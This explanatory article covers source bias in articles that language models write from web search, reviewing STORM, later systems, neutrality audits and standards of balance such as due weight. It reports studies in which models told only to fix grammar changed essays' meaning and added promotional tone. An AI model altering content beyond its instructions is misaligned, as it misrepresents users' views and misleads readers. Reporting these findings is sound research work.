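# Source bias in articles that language models write from web search

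## How an article is written from search results

Source bias transfer happens when computer-generated text takes on the viewpoint, emphasis or tone of its source. It matters because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write long, cited articles from whatever pages a web search returns. Those pages contain opinions, give some subjects extra attention and quite often promote something for sale. An article can reproduce these biases even when all its citations are accurate.

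Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, listed source bias transfer among the problems left open by STORM, their article-writing system. Source bias transfer concerns what a page favours, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Information-retrieval papers use the shorter phrase "source bias" differently. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tendency of a retriever (the component that finds documents for a query) to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with much the same meaning. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) traces both the presence and the direction of that tendency to the retriever's training.

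### Search engines that answer, and agents that research

In retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind these articles, a search finds documents and the model then writes from them. In the older form, the search runs once, over a fixed collection such as a company's manuals. Someone has chosen what belongs in that collection, which is not true of the open web.

Two kinds of product apply the technique to the web. A generative search engine, such as Google's AI Overviews, answers a query with a short summary that cites web pages. A deep research agent searches over many rounds, chooses its own queries and writes a long cited report. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between summarising search results and reasoning through several steps to produce a report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an agent that works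 through hundreds of sources in 5 to 30 minutes. Since February 2026, users have been able to restrict this agent to sites they trust, which also limits whose views it can find, whether or not they intend that.

The important difference for bias is that an agent builds on its own findings. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such agents, divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. In its scheme, each new query depends on the evidence gathered so far. The first pages an agent finds therefore influence what it looks for next.

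Retrieving hundreds of pages may not average out the slant of any single site, because many queries can lead back to the same few pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions in 11 topic groups to several agents. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

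### From a question to an article

Take a question that Google uses in its guidance for website owners: how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds. Suppose someone wants a whole article on it. (The question and the three queries below are Google's. The rest of the story is invention, though the steps are the usual ones.)

The model starts by turning the question into search queries. Google calls this query fan-out and gives three examples: "best herbicides for lawns", a query about removing weeds without chemicals, and one about preventing weeds. The wording of a query strongly affects which sources come up. Someone who types "best herbicides" has already settled on herbicide and is probably close to buying some, so the results will tend towards shops, manufacturers and review sites that earn a commission. The query about avoiding chemicals brings up gardeners who would rather not spray. None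 of the three queries targets the views of people who think clover and dandelions are fine where they are, because the original question was worded as if the lawn needed fixing.

A search engine then ranks pages for each query. Google's generative features use its core search ranking, so they start from much the same order of pages as an ordinary search. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that every document can be highly relevant to the query while the set covers only one side of a dispute. For example, the top ten results may all be relevant pages from companies that sell weedkiller. How many pages the system reads is also a choice. It may open only the first ten for each query out of the candidate pool, which is all the documents available on the question.

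Next, because whole pages take up too much room, the system splits them into passages and keeps those closest in meaning to the query. For example, a university's gardening page might have one paragraph on which herbicide kills dandelions and a later one on why they come back. For the query "best herbicides for lawns", the system keeps the first paragraph and drops the second. The article then cites the university but omits the page's main caution.

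The model then writes an outline, which settles how much space each topic gets. If the headings are "Choosing a herbicide", "When to spray", "Spraying safely" and "Other methods", most of the article will be about chemicals. (How much space chemicals should get depends on due weight, meaning space in proportion to a view's prominence in reliable sources.) The outline can also affect which evidence the model uses. STORM uses each section's headings to retrieve matching references from those it has collected, so a view with no heading will probably get no references.

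The model then drafts each section from its own passages and attaches citations. Much of what can go wrong at this stage concerns how the draft attributes claims. If a manufacturer says on its website that a product kills weeds down to the root, the draft can report this as the manufacturer's claim or state it as fact with a link to the page. It can also repeat the manufacturer's adjectives with or without attribution.

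Last, the model revises the article. In STORM, it deletes repetition across the sections and writes a summary for the top. Both steps can lose caveats. A caveat that belongs in three sections looks like repetition, so the model may delete it where it is still needed. A summary tends to keep the headline result and drop its conditions, which readers in a hurry then miss because they read only the summary.

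### Four faults

Complaints about machine-written articles tend to run together four faults, and a check that catches one of them may be blind to the others. An imaginary weedkiller, Verdacide, will serve to separate them. Suppose that a university tried it on forty lawns. After six weeks nine dandelions in ten were dead. By the following spring most of them had grown back, and lawns whose owners had merely mown higher had no more dandelions than the sprayed ones. An article that cites the trial report might then contain:

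- A false statement: "Verdacide killed every dandelion in the trial." It killed nine in ten.
- A statement that its citation does not support: "Verdacide breaks down in the soil within a fortnight." Perhaps it does, but the trial never measured the soil.
- A true but one-sided selection: "Verdacide killed nine dandelions in ten within six weeks", and not a word about the spring.
- A promotional tone: "Verdacide makes short work of even the most stubborn dandelions." There is a fact in there somewhere, dressed for sale.

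One-sided selection has long existed in journalism, where it is called cherry-picking. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines it as presenting only the material that supports a particular narrative and leaving out contrary information that was readily available. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives a real example. A conservative German newspaper reported a poll about the public broadcaster ARD, which conservatives often accuse of leaning left. The newspaper wrote that half of the respondents found ARD's programmes balanced and 22 percent found that they leaned left. Both figures were correct, but it left out the 19 percent who found ARD conservative. With that figure included, the public looks about evenly split over which way the broadcaster leans.

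Here is how the same thing might look in a generated article, again with Verdacide:

> Verdacide is a selective herbicide for home lawns. In a university trial on forty lawns, it killed nine in ten dandelions within six weeks. Most of the lawns' owners said they would use it again. One box treats an average garden and costs about £12.

If the passage cites the product label, the trial report (twice) and a shop, a checker who opens all four links will find every sentence supported. Nothing in the passage is false, and its tone is restrained. But a reader will conclude that Verdacide solves the problem, because the passage omits the spring count and the result for mowing higher, both of which are in the trial report. A citation check misses this omission because it covers only the sentences in the article.

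Automatic faithfulness scores, which measure how well an answer agrees with its source documents, also fail to detect slant in those documents. Yang and colleagues note that an answer can faithfully restate one-sided material and still score well. If anything, a model that follows its sources closely will reproduce their slant more reliably than one that doesn't.

In their audit, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measure one-sidedness separately from citation accuracy. They split each answer into statements and use a language model to judge whether each source supports each statement. On debate questions worded to lean one way, they also label each statement as for, against or neutral, and count an answer as one-sided unless it has at least one statement for and one against. GPT-5's deep research mode was one-sided on 54.7% of the debate questions, and Copilot on 94.8%. Citation accuracy ranged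 from 40% to 80% across the systems. These products have changed since 2025, so the percentages may no longer hold. The rule is lenient in that an answer with nineteen statements in favour and one against passes. It may also be too strict, since the evidence on some questions does point one way.

### Inherited and learned bias

The bias described so far is inherited from the retrieved pages, through the system's choices among them. A language model also has learned bias, which comes from its training text and would be present even if the search returned nothing. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues observe that models absorb so much from this text that it is hard to ensure that an answer rests only on the retrieved documents.

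Promotional tone that comes from a source is easily confused with promotional tone that the model adds. According to the Wikipedia editors' guide described in The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*, AI tools often drift into the language of advertising, especially on cultural topics. One example in the guide says that the Algerian city of Douéra "captivates both residents and visitors alike". The model might have taken a sentence like that from a tourist board's website, or it might have added the tone itself while working from a dry municipal page. To find out, somebody has to open the cited page and check whether it uses the same promotional language.

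Learned bias is easier to see when a model revises a text, because revision doesn't require a search. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars, written by university students in 2021, under various instructions. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning. One revision nearly reversed a student's opinion. The student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. In the "corrected" version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently enough to enjoy their advantages.

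All three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) shifted the essays in a common direction, while students' own revisions of the same essays went in many directions. The models also had an expert's comments on each essay, which makes the grammar-only condition somewhat harder to interpret, but the students had those comments too. The models were lightweight, and newer ones have since surpassed them, so the size of the effect may be different today.

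*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's political bias combines with the bias of the documents it is given. Six models answered politically contested questions by choosing between a liberal and a conservative answer, once with no document and once with a single retrieved document. Their choices were scored on a scale from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative). The retrieved documents alone scored −0.43. Adding them moved Llama 3.1 8B from −0.85 to −0.50 and Gemma 2 9B from −0.14 to −0.25. The documents made Llama more moderate and Gemma less so, apparently because they were less slanted than Llama and more slanted than Gemma.

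That explanation doesn't cover every result. In a second task, the models had to name a famous person, such as an athlete, and a negative score meant a preference for men. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.52 alone and the documents scored −0.25, but together they scored −0.62, so the two preferences reinforced each other.

Kim and colleagues summarise the relationship in a linear formula:

*R* = *s* × *E* + *L* + *ε*

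*R* is the lean of the complete system, *E* the lean of the retrieved documents and *L* the lean of the model with no document. The sensitivity *s* is how strongly a change in the documents affects the answer, and *ε* covers everything else, such as a document's quality or relevance. The formula is weak at predicting *R* from scratch. For Llama on the political questions, any positive *s* gives a result below −0.85, but the measured figure was −0.50, so *ε* has to account for a large difference. The formula predicts changes in *R* much better. When the researchers swapped in retrievers with different leanings, the system's lean increased nearly linearly with that of the documents.

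In most of the systems that Kim and colleagues tested, giving the model a neutral set of documents would not have been enough to produce a neutral text. To bring the overall lean to zero, the retriever usually had to lean the opposite way from the model. The experiment used short answers based on one document each, and a long article that draws on a hundred pages may behave differently.

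## What Wikipedia editors found in machine-written drafts

Shao and colleagues at Stanford University identified source bias transfer after paying ten experienced Wikipedia editors to review STORM's articles. The editors preferred these articles to those of a simpler system, but most complained about the tone.

### How STORM works

A language model that is simply told to ask questions about a topic tends to ask what, when and where, so it collects surface facts. STORM tries to get better questions by giving the model a perspective to ask from and by letting it read each answer before it asks the next question. It works like this:

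1. The model lists related topics, and STORM fetches the tables of contents of Wikipedia's articles on them. From these the model draws up five perspectives, each in the form of an imaginary Wikipedia editor with a particular focus. STORM adds a sixth editor, who covers the basic facts.
2. For each perspective, the model simulates a conversation of up to five questions between that editor and an expert on the topic.
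3. To answer a question, the model breaks it into search queries. A filter with fixed rules, which follow Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources, removes results from untrustworthy sites. The model answers from the remaining pages, and STORM saves them as references.
4. The model writes an outline from memory and then revises it using the conversations.
5. The model drafts each section from the references that best match its headings.

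GPT-3.5 ran the conversations, and GPT-4 wrote the final articles because GPT-3.5 is less faithful to its sources when it has to cite them. Both models are now several generations old. The published instructions for the research and outlining steps call for informative, well-supported answers but contain nothing about neutrality.

A perspective in STORM is more like a speciality than an opinion. Shao and colleagues give the example of an event planner who asks about transport and the budget when researching the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics. A sports historian would ask about other things without necessarily disagreeing with the planner.

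Perspectives lead the system to more pages. Shao and colleagues removed parts of STORM in turn while keeping the total number of questions the same. The full system collected an average of 99.83 different references per article, compared with 54.36 without perspectives and 39.56 without conversations, when the model had to produce all its questions at once. Human-written Wikipedia articles on the same topics averaged 90.1. These figures count pages, and a hundred pages can easily include thirty write-ups of the same press release.

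### What the editors reported

Each editor had made at least 500 edits to Wikipedia and had more than a year's experience, and three had over 15 years. For each of 20 topics, two editors compared an article by STORM with one by a simpler system. The simpler system also searched the web and worked from an outline, but it didn't use different perspectives or simulated conversations. The editors preferred STORM's article in 26 of the 40 comparisons and the simpler system's in the other 14.

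The editors also rated every article from 1 to 7 on five qualities. STORM's clearest gain was in organisation, where it averaged 4.00 against the simpler system's 3.25. Its lead in coverage (4.00 against 3.58) could be due to chance. The two systems scored about the same on verifiability (3.80 for STORM and 3.85 for the simpler system), so STORM's more thorough research had not made its claims easier to check. Editors who preferred the simpler system often marked STORM down on verifiability. Their comments suggest this was because its articles drew unverifiable connections between facts, or between a fact and the topic, which a model has more opportunity to do when it reads more pages.

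Seven of the ten editors wrote in their free comments that STORM's articles sounded "emotional" or "unneutral", although they weren't asked to rate neutrality. Shao and colleagues based their five rating scales on Wikipedia's criteria for a "Good Article" but left out the neutrality criterion. They added a scale for interest level, which isn't among Wikipedia's criteria, and gave top marks for "a compelling narrative". Lack of neutrality was the most frequent complaint in the comments, with 12 mentions, followed by irrelevant connections with 11 and missing information with six.

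In the article on Lahaina, a town in Hawaii, an editor counted 17 uses of the word "significant" and objected to vague claims about political importance and "pivotal role[s]". Another editor thought that the article on Taylor Swift's album *Speak Now (Taylor's Version)* summarised its subject well but was plainly biased in her favour. The article on *Gehraiyaan*, an Indian film, stated that the film had featured in a festival "highlighting the power of stories in reshaping narratives about communities". The editor conceded that "technically the source says that", but thought it read as promotion in Wikipedia's own voice.

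Most of these complaints concern promotional tone, and few concern a missing side of an argument, perhaps because tone is easier to spot. An editor can recognize "pivotal role" as puffery just by reading it, but has to know or research the subject to notice a missing viewpoint. The choice of topics probably matters too. Shao and colleagues drew them from the pages that Wikipedia's editors had changed most in each month from February 2022 to September 2023, which included many disasters, deaths and new releases. Press coverage of such events is emotional, and the events often involve no dispute. The study is decent evidence of a problem with tone, but it can't show how often STORM leaves out a viewpoint.

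The published count of complaints covers only STORM's articles, so the simpler system may have drawn more or fewer. One comment praises the work "the AI" did, so at least one editor knew that a machine had written the text. Knowing this may have made some editors stricter.

### Were the sources to blame?

Shao and colleagues attribute the tone mainly to the sources. They argue that STORM takes its material from the internet, which isn't neutral and contains a lot of promotional content. This is plausible, but they ran no experiment to test it. They could have given the same pages to several models, or to a human writer, and compared the drafts. They could also have given one model two sets of pages with the same facts, one written in a gushing tone and the other in a plain one. Without such a test, the explanation rests on the editors' comments, which don't consistently support it.

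The explanation fits the *Gehraiyaan* sentence well, because the editor found the claim in the source, but it doesn't account well for the 17 uses of "significant". An article about a town draws on many writers, who are unlikely to all share a favourite adjective. GPT-4 wrote every section, so its own habits of praise are the more likely cause. The same article said that religion was "the paramount aspect of Hawaiian life in Lahaina" and cited a page about religion in Hawaii that doesn't mention Lahaina, so the model applied the page's contents to the town, whatever the page's tone.

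The one STORM article that Shao and colleagues print in full is about Taylor Hawkins, the Foo Fighters drummer who died in 2022. It twice calls him "an unforgettable icon", citing the same reference both times, and says he had an "indomitable spirit". As with the sentence about Douéra, readers would have to check the cited pages to find out where the words came from. The section on his death is headed "Tragic Passing". STORM sets headings in the outline, so some of the emotional language was there before the model drafted any sections.

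The Hawkins case also shows a limit of filtering sources by site. When a well-known musician dies, newspapers that would pass almost any reliability test print tributes, which favor their subject. STORM's rules cover only the site, not the page's content, so they don't exclude tributes or even ensure that a page is relevant. In an article about LK-99, a supposed superconductor, STORM cited a guide to the best graphics settings for the video game *Battlefield 2042*.

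Finding more references did not solve the problem either. Perspectives nearly doubled the number of pages that STORM found, but the editors still said the results were not neutral. The sources could still be part of the cause, since a hundred favorable pages will bias an article as much as fifty. The result suggests that a system needs different pages, and perhaps a different way of writing from them, more than it needs additional pages.

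Shao and colleagues proposed two remedies but tested neither. They suggested improving retrieval to cover different viewpoints and adding a module to sift the content of pages before the model writes. Other groups have since tried versions of both. Better viewpoint coverage would help most on disputed subjects, of which this study had few. Sifting might have caught the page behind the *Gehraiyaan* sentence. But both remedies act before drafting starts, so neither would have removed "significant" if GPT-4 added the word.

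### Whether later systems measured neutrality

One might expect the next article-writing systems to have made neutrality a target. Mostly they didn't even measure it.

Several of the same researchers built Co-STORM, which Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Into the Unknown Unknowns*, designed so that a person can join the simulated conversation. It has several experts and a moderator, and when the experts have gone on about one point for too long, the moderator brings up something that the search found but nobody used. To choose it, Co-STORM gives each unused passage a score:

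score = cos(*i*, *t*)^α × (1 − cos(*i*, *q*))^(1−α)

Here *i* is the passage, *t* is the topic and *q* is the question that led to the passage. The cosine measures how close two texts are in meaning, and α, set to 0.5, balances the two parts. A passage scores highly if it is close to the topic but far from the question. Such a passage could equally be a neglected view or an advertisement, because the formula doesn't include the passage's stance or who published it.

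The instruction for choosing experts does suggest inviting "speakers having opposite stands on the topic", which is closer to viewpoint coverage than anything in STORM. However, Jiang and colleagues scored the finished reports on relevance, breadth, depth and novelty, so their scores don't show whether the suggestion made the reports more balanced. They also measured how much the retrieved pages differed in meaning, but this is a poor substitute for measuring viewpoint coverage. Pages about a film's music and its costumes differ a lot even if both are publicity, while two opposed reviews of its ending may score as fairly similar.

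The closest Jiang and colleagues came to testing neutrality was asking 20 volunteers to compare Co-STORM with either Google Search or an ordinary chatbot and say which dealt better with echo chambers. The volunteers favoured Co-STORM, but that was their impression, and people in an echo chamber are badly placed to notice it. Co-STORM kept STORM's filter on sites, yet they still named bias from the internet as the main risk of their work.

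OmniThink, the agent that kept retrieving the same YouTube video, alternates between searching and summarising what it has learned. Xi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *OmniThink*, report that it found 120.63 different pages per article, against 16.56 for STORM. (That is far below the 99.83 in STORM's own paper, and the topics and settings differed, so such counts don't carry over from one study to another.) They used the same four qualities as Jiang and colleagues and added knowledge density, the number of distinct facts divided by the length of the article. An article that gives only the favourable facts, and gives each of them once, would have an excellent knowledge density. *Beyond Outlining*, which *Beyond Outlining* (2025)

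 takes as the first half of its title, is the aim of another such system. Its designers reran STORM with GPT-4o and scored the reports on the same four qualities again.

*Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes MOG, a system that breaks web pages into single facts, groups similar facts and derives the article's headings from the groups. On STORM's set of topics, citations supported more of MOG's text than of STORM's (scores of 85.07 and 77.49). Yu and colleagues also counted names and figures and measured the overlap with human-written articles, but they didn't measure neutrality.

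MOG's design could improve or worsen balance. Breaking pages into bare facts might remove promotional adjectives, but a section gets more subsections when the search has found more material for it, so the topics that dominant sources write about most will tend to get the most space. As an example of the problem they wanted to solve, Yu and colleagues give an outline that has a "Controversies" heading but no documents to go under it. MOG is designed to avoid such headings, which stops a model from inventing a controversy but also removes a hint that the search may have missed a real one.

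*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored neutrality separately. Deep research agents wrote articles on 100 subjects for which Wikipedia had a recent Good Article. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared each generated article with Wikipedia's on 39 criteria and had to pick a winner on each. Ten of the criteria concern neutrality, such as giving views due weight and not stating opinions as facts. Words like "iconic" and "renowned" come under writing quality instead. A score of 50% would mean the model picked the agent's article as often as Wikipedia's.

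| System (December 2025) | Neutrality wins | Breadth wins |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 46.1% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 26.1% | 59.9% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 20.4% | 37.6% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 19.4% | 27.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent matched LangChain with GPT-5 on breadth but won less than half as often on neutrality. So Co-STORM's and OmniThink's high marks for breadth don't show how neutral their articles were.

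The two LangChain rows bear on the question that Shao and colleagues left open. LangChain's agent can run on different models, and it used the same search engine in both tests. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised its neutrality score from 19.4% to 54.2%, which suggests that the model matters a great deal. But the model also chooses the search queries, so the two versions will have read different pages. The scores for writing and breadth rose by about as much, and the judge may simply rate a better article higher on every criterion. Wang and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human annotators 83.59% of the time, but they tested this on only ten pairs of articles and gave no separate figure for neutrality.

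The largest example of machine-written articles is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 and writes with its model Grok. *What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that Grokipedia's articles cite twice as many sources as Wikipedia's, but a lower share of those sources is reliable. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate the neutrality of both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians. By these ratings, 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's were biased, more often in the politician's favour than against. All four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia.

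The Wikipedia figure is the kind of baseline that the STORM study lacked, and it is well above zero. Neither percentage means much by itself, however, because DeepSeek rated 86.9% of all the articles neutral and Claude, another judge, only 25%. Vlahos and colleagues looked only at finished articles, so they can't tell how much of the praise in Grok's articles came from its sources and how much Grok added.

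## Deciding what a balanced article should represent

Measuring an article's bias requires a standard for what a balanced article would contain. Suppose nine in ten doctors recommend a treatment and the rest oppose it. An article that gives the opponents a tenth of its space is balanced if space should be proportional to expert opinion, but it gives them too little if both sides should get equal space. Better measurement won't settle which standard is right, because we have to choose a standard before we can measure bias.

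*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) proposes a "Representation" score for news recommenders, the programs that choose which articles a reader sees. The score compares each opinion's share of the recommendations with its share in a reference distribution, and zero means a perfect match. The publisher has to supply the reference. A publisher who wants to show society as it is uses each opinion's share of the available coverage, while one who wants debate gives all opinions the same share. A publisher who wants to challenge the powerful can invert the proportions, so that the rarest opinion gets the most room. The same recommendations can therefore score perfectly for one publisher and badly for another, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't consider any of these aims inherently better.

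A cited article can aim for three main kinds of balance. Equal space gives opposing sides the same amount of coverage. Proportional balance reflects the mix of views in a chosen group, such as everyone who has reviewed a hotel. Due weight, which is Wikipedia's rule, covers each view according to its prominence in reliable sources. None of these achieves perfect neutrality. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) accepts this but still recommends approximating neutrality, arguing that it comes in degrees.

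### Five places for twenty pages

Suppose a search on whether gardeners should use Verdacide, the imaginary weedkiller, returns 20 pages, and the system has room for five. Fourteen of the 20 are in favour: 12 shops and gardening blogs, a gardening magazine and an association of groundskeepers. Four are against: a university's advice service, a consumer magazine and two private blogs. The report of the university trial and a regulator's safety assessment are neutral.

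Giving each side equal space means taking two pages for, two against, and a neutral page for the fifth place. The same split also exists as a fixed quota.

A proportional target gives supporters 3.5 places, opponents one and neutral pages half a place. The system has to choose whole pages, so it takes either four supporting pages and one opposing page, or three supporting, one opposing and one neutral. With so few places, rounding decides whether a neutral page is included.

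These counts can't determine due weight, because it depends on who published the pages. An editor might well choose the trial report, the regulator's assessment, the university's advice, the consumer magazine and the gardening magazine, which makes one source for, two against and two neutral. Another editor might choose the groundskeepers instead of the regulator, and the two editors would have to debate the choice.

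Now suppose the 12 shops and blogs all copied one press release from Verdacide's manufacturer. Some may believe what they copied, but copying it isn't evidence that they do. If the release counts as one source, the supporters have three separate sources, the opponents four and the neutral side two.

| Target | Counting every page | Counting the press release once |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 2 for, 2 against, 1 neutral | 2 for, 2 against, 1 neutral |
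| Proportional | 4 for, 1 against; or 3 for, 1 against, 1 neutral | 2 for, 2 against, 1 neutral |
| Due weight (one editor's choice) | 1 for, 2 against, 2 neutral | 1 for, 2 against, 2 neutral |

The proportional selection changes completely and now matches equal space. The equal-space numbers stay the same, but a system that picks its two supporting pages at random from the 14 will pick two copies of the release nearly three times in four, and the case for Verdacide will then rest on its manufacturer alone. Due weight doesn't change because the editor wouldn't have used the shops' pages anyway. If 12 respected newspapers had printed the release, the editor might have been misled too.

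The selection of pages also doesn't determine how much of the article each side gets. A model can read two pages from each side and still give the supporters three paragraphs and the opponents one sentence.

### The case for equal space

In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger argues that readers should be unable to tell which side of a controversy an article's writers are on. His general rule is to "assign equal space to competing views". When many views compete, he allows space in proportion to each view's support, but only as an imperfect solution.

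Sanger's best argument is that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so editors who first decide which sources are reliable have already taken a side. His example is the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He says that Wikipedia's editors banned the theory from some articles and called it a conspiracy theory in others while scientists were starting to discuss it seriously. An equal-space rule would have kept the theory in those articles.

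There is also some evidence that readers accept equal space. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the neutral answer to a divisive question by how much each side approves of it. The definition first excludes any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Of the remaining answers, the neutral one has the smallest gap in approval between the sides. To find it, the study had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. Some answers were a model's ordinary response, some argued for one side, and some gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs.

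On a scale from 0 to 1, the two-paragraph answers, which gave each side one paragraph, averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. One-sided answers scored a little higher with the side they favoured (about 0.75) and much lower with the other (below 0.5). GPT's ordinary answers scored 0.60 and 0.72 with conservatives and liberals respectively. Although crude, the two-paragraph format was the most neutral of the eight kinds of answer on 60% of the issues.

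Approval doesn't work as a test of fairness on every topic. On abortion, conservatives' approval dropped by 26% when the answer included the other side, and one participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". More importantly, Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values, such as whether to support carbon taxes, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Approval is a sensible test when neither side can be shown to be wrong, but a popular answer to a factual question may be false.

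Another weakness of equal space is that someone has to count the sides. If the opponents of Verdacide split into those who prefer mowing and those who like dandelions, they can claim two-thirds of the space without gaining any supporters. Adding views also doesn't necessarily make an answer look fairer. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study in which answers that covered more of the reasonable viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality.

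### Due weight and false balance

Wikipedia's policy on the neutral point of view requires articles to represent views "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Articles must cover all the significant views that reliable sources have published, "in proportion to the prominence of each viewpoint in those sources". A view's popularity with the general public or Wikipedia's editors doesn't affect how much weight it gets.

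False balance makes views look evenly matched when one has much more evidence or support. The policy forbids giving "a false impression of parity". Its example is a sentence that cites Simon Wiesenthal on the extermination of the Jews and then David Irving, who disputes it, giving them equal space although only a tiny minority shares Irving's view. Editors don't have to present fringe theories beside mainstream scholarship "as if they were of equal validity", and may leave out the smallest minorities, as the article on the Earth leaves out people who think it is flat.

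Due weight works well because it adapts to the state of the dispute. Where reputable sources contradict one another and are about equally prominent, editors should describe both positions, which comes close to giving them equal space. Where the sources agree, the article simply states the fact. Editors also don't have to reject a source for being biased. They can attribute its opinions and balance it with other sources.

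Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first year, adds a practical argument in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). When editors disagree about weight, the rule leads them to look for more and better sources, which improves the article. (The co-founder is Sanger. Wikipedia banned him for recruiting outside supporters to sway its decisions, not for disliking the policy.) The rule depends on editors doing this work, and Gustafson admits that less popular articles don't reliably get this attention. She describes routinely repairing ones that flatter their subjects.

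Sanger rejects the idea of false balance. He argues that calling a balance between two views false means declaring one of them true. That doesn't follow, because an editor can hold that an article misstates how much support a view has without ruling on who is right. Sanger himself accepts that articles can say a view belongs to a small minority. His objection about reliable sources is harder to answer. If those sources are slow or share a prejudice, an article that gives views due weight will repeat the mistake.

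A web search returns the pages that rank well for one query, not all the reliable sources on a topic. Counting the pages that support each view therefore doesn't show how much weight the view deserves, even after unreliable sites are removed. To apply due weight, a language model would need to look for reviews, reference works and expert bodies that describe the state of the dispute, and judge how far each represents the field.

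Models may not be especially prone to false balance without an instruction to present both sides. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, put questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution to three small open models, with users who expressed varying degrees of doubt. In single exchanges, none of the models responded to the doubt by presenting the science as one view among several. On climate, Llama used language asserting the consensus roughly three times as often when the user was strongly sceptical, though its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. The experiment didn't involve web search. An instruction to give both sides equal space could easily introduce a false balance that the model would otherwise have avoided.

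### Matching a body of opinion

Designers of retrieval-augmented generation have mostly focused on questions with right answers. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 36 of the field's test sets and found only one that tests how well a system summarizes opinions. Their position paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, written at Amazon, makes the fullest case for a proportional target.

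It starts from the difference between asking what the US corporate tax rate is and asking what small business owners think of tax policy. If pages disagree about the rate, some of them are wrong or out of date, and further reading should lead to a single answer. If owners disagree about the policy, further reading should give a clearer picture of how they divide. The first kind of uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance. The second is aleatoric, meaning that the variety is really there. As the collection of documents *D* grows, what the system believes about the state of affairs *θ* should behave like this:

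Settled question: *P*(*θ* | *D*) → *δ*(*θ* − *θ*\*)

Question on which people differ: *P*(*θ* | *D*) → *P*pop(*θ*)

Here *θ*\* is the true answer, *δ* puts all the probability on that answer, and *P*pop is the distribution of opinions in the population. A system that treats the owners' question like the one about the tax rate will look for a single correct answer and discard all other opinions as noise.

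To measure how well retrieved pages match the population, Agrawal and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each set of opinions as a heap of sand along a line from "against" to "for". The distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it has to move. In symbols:

*W*ₚ(*Q*, *P*pop) = ( inf over *γ* of ∫ ‖*x* − *y*‖^*p* d*γ*(*x*, *y*) )^(1/*p*)

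*Q* is the distribution of opinions in the retrieved pages, *γ* is a plan for moving each opinion *x* in one distribution to a position *y* in the other, and "inf" selects the plan that takes the least work. With *p* = 1, the work is the amount moved times the distance. With *p* = 2, long moves take disproportionately more work.

The 20 Verdacide pages show how the metric behaves. With "against" at −1, "neutral" at 0, "for" at +1 and *p* = 1, a selection of four pages for and one against is 0.1 away from the full set. The equal-space selection is 0.5 away, and so is a selection of five pages for, because a fifth of the weight has to move two steps and a tenth has to move one. By this metric, the equal-space selection is as bad as the one with no opponents, so a designer has to choose the target before the metric.

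The Representation score of Vrijenhoek and colleagues uses a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which doesn't account for "neutral" being closer to "for" than "against" is. Unless adjusted, the divergence also becomes infinite when a selection omits an opinion entirely, which would disqualify the four-to-one selection merely because it has no neutral page.

The complete objective in the position paper has three parts, and lower is better:

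*L* = *W*₂(*P*pop, *Q*) + *α* *W*₂(*P*pop, *P*reader) + *β* max *Δ*g

The first part is coverage, the match between the population and the retrieved pages. The second is fidelity, the match between the population and the impression a reader takes from the answer. The third is fairness. *Δ*g is the mismatch for one group of people, such as new sellers, and the formula penalises the largest *Δ*g. The designer chooses the weights *α* and *β*. Agrawal and colleagues say that current systems can't optimise the formula directly.

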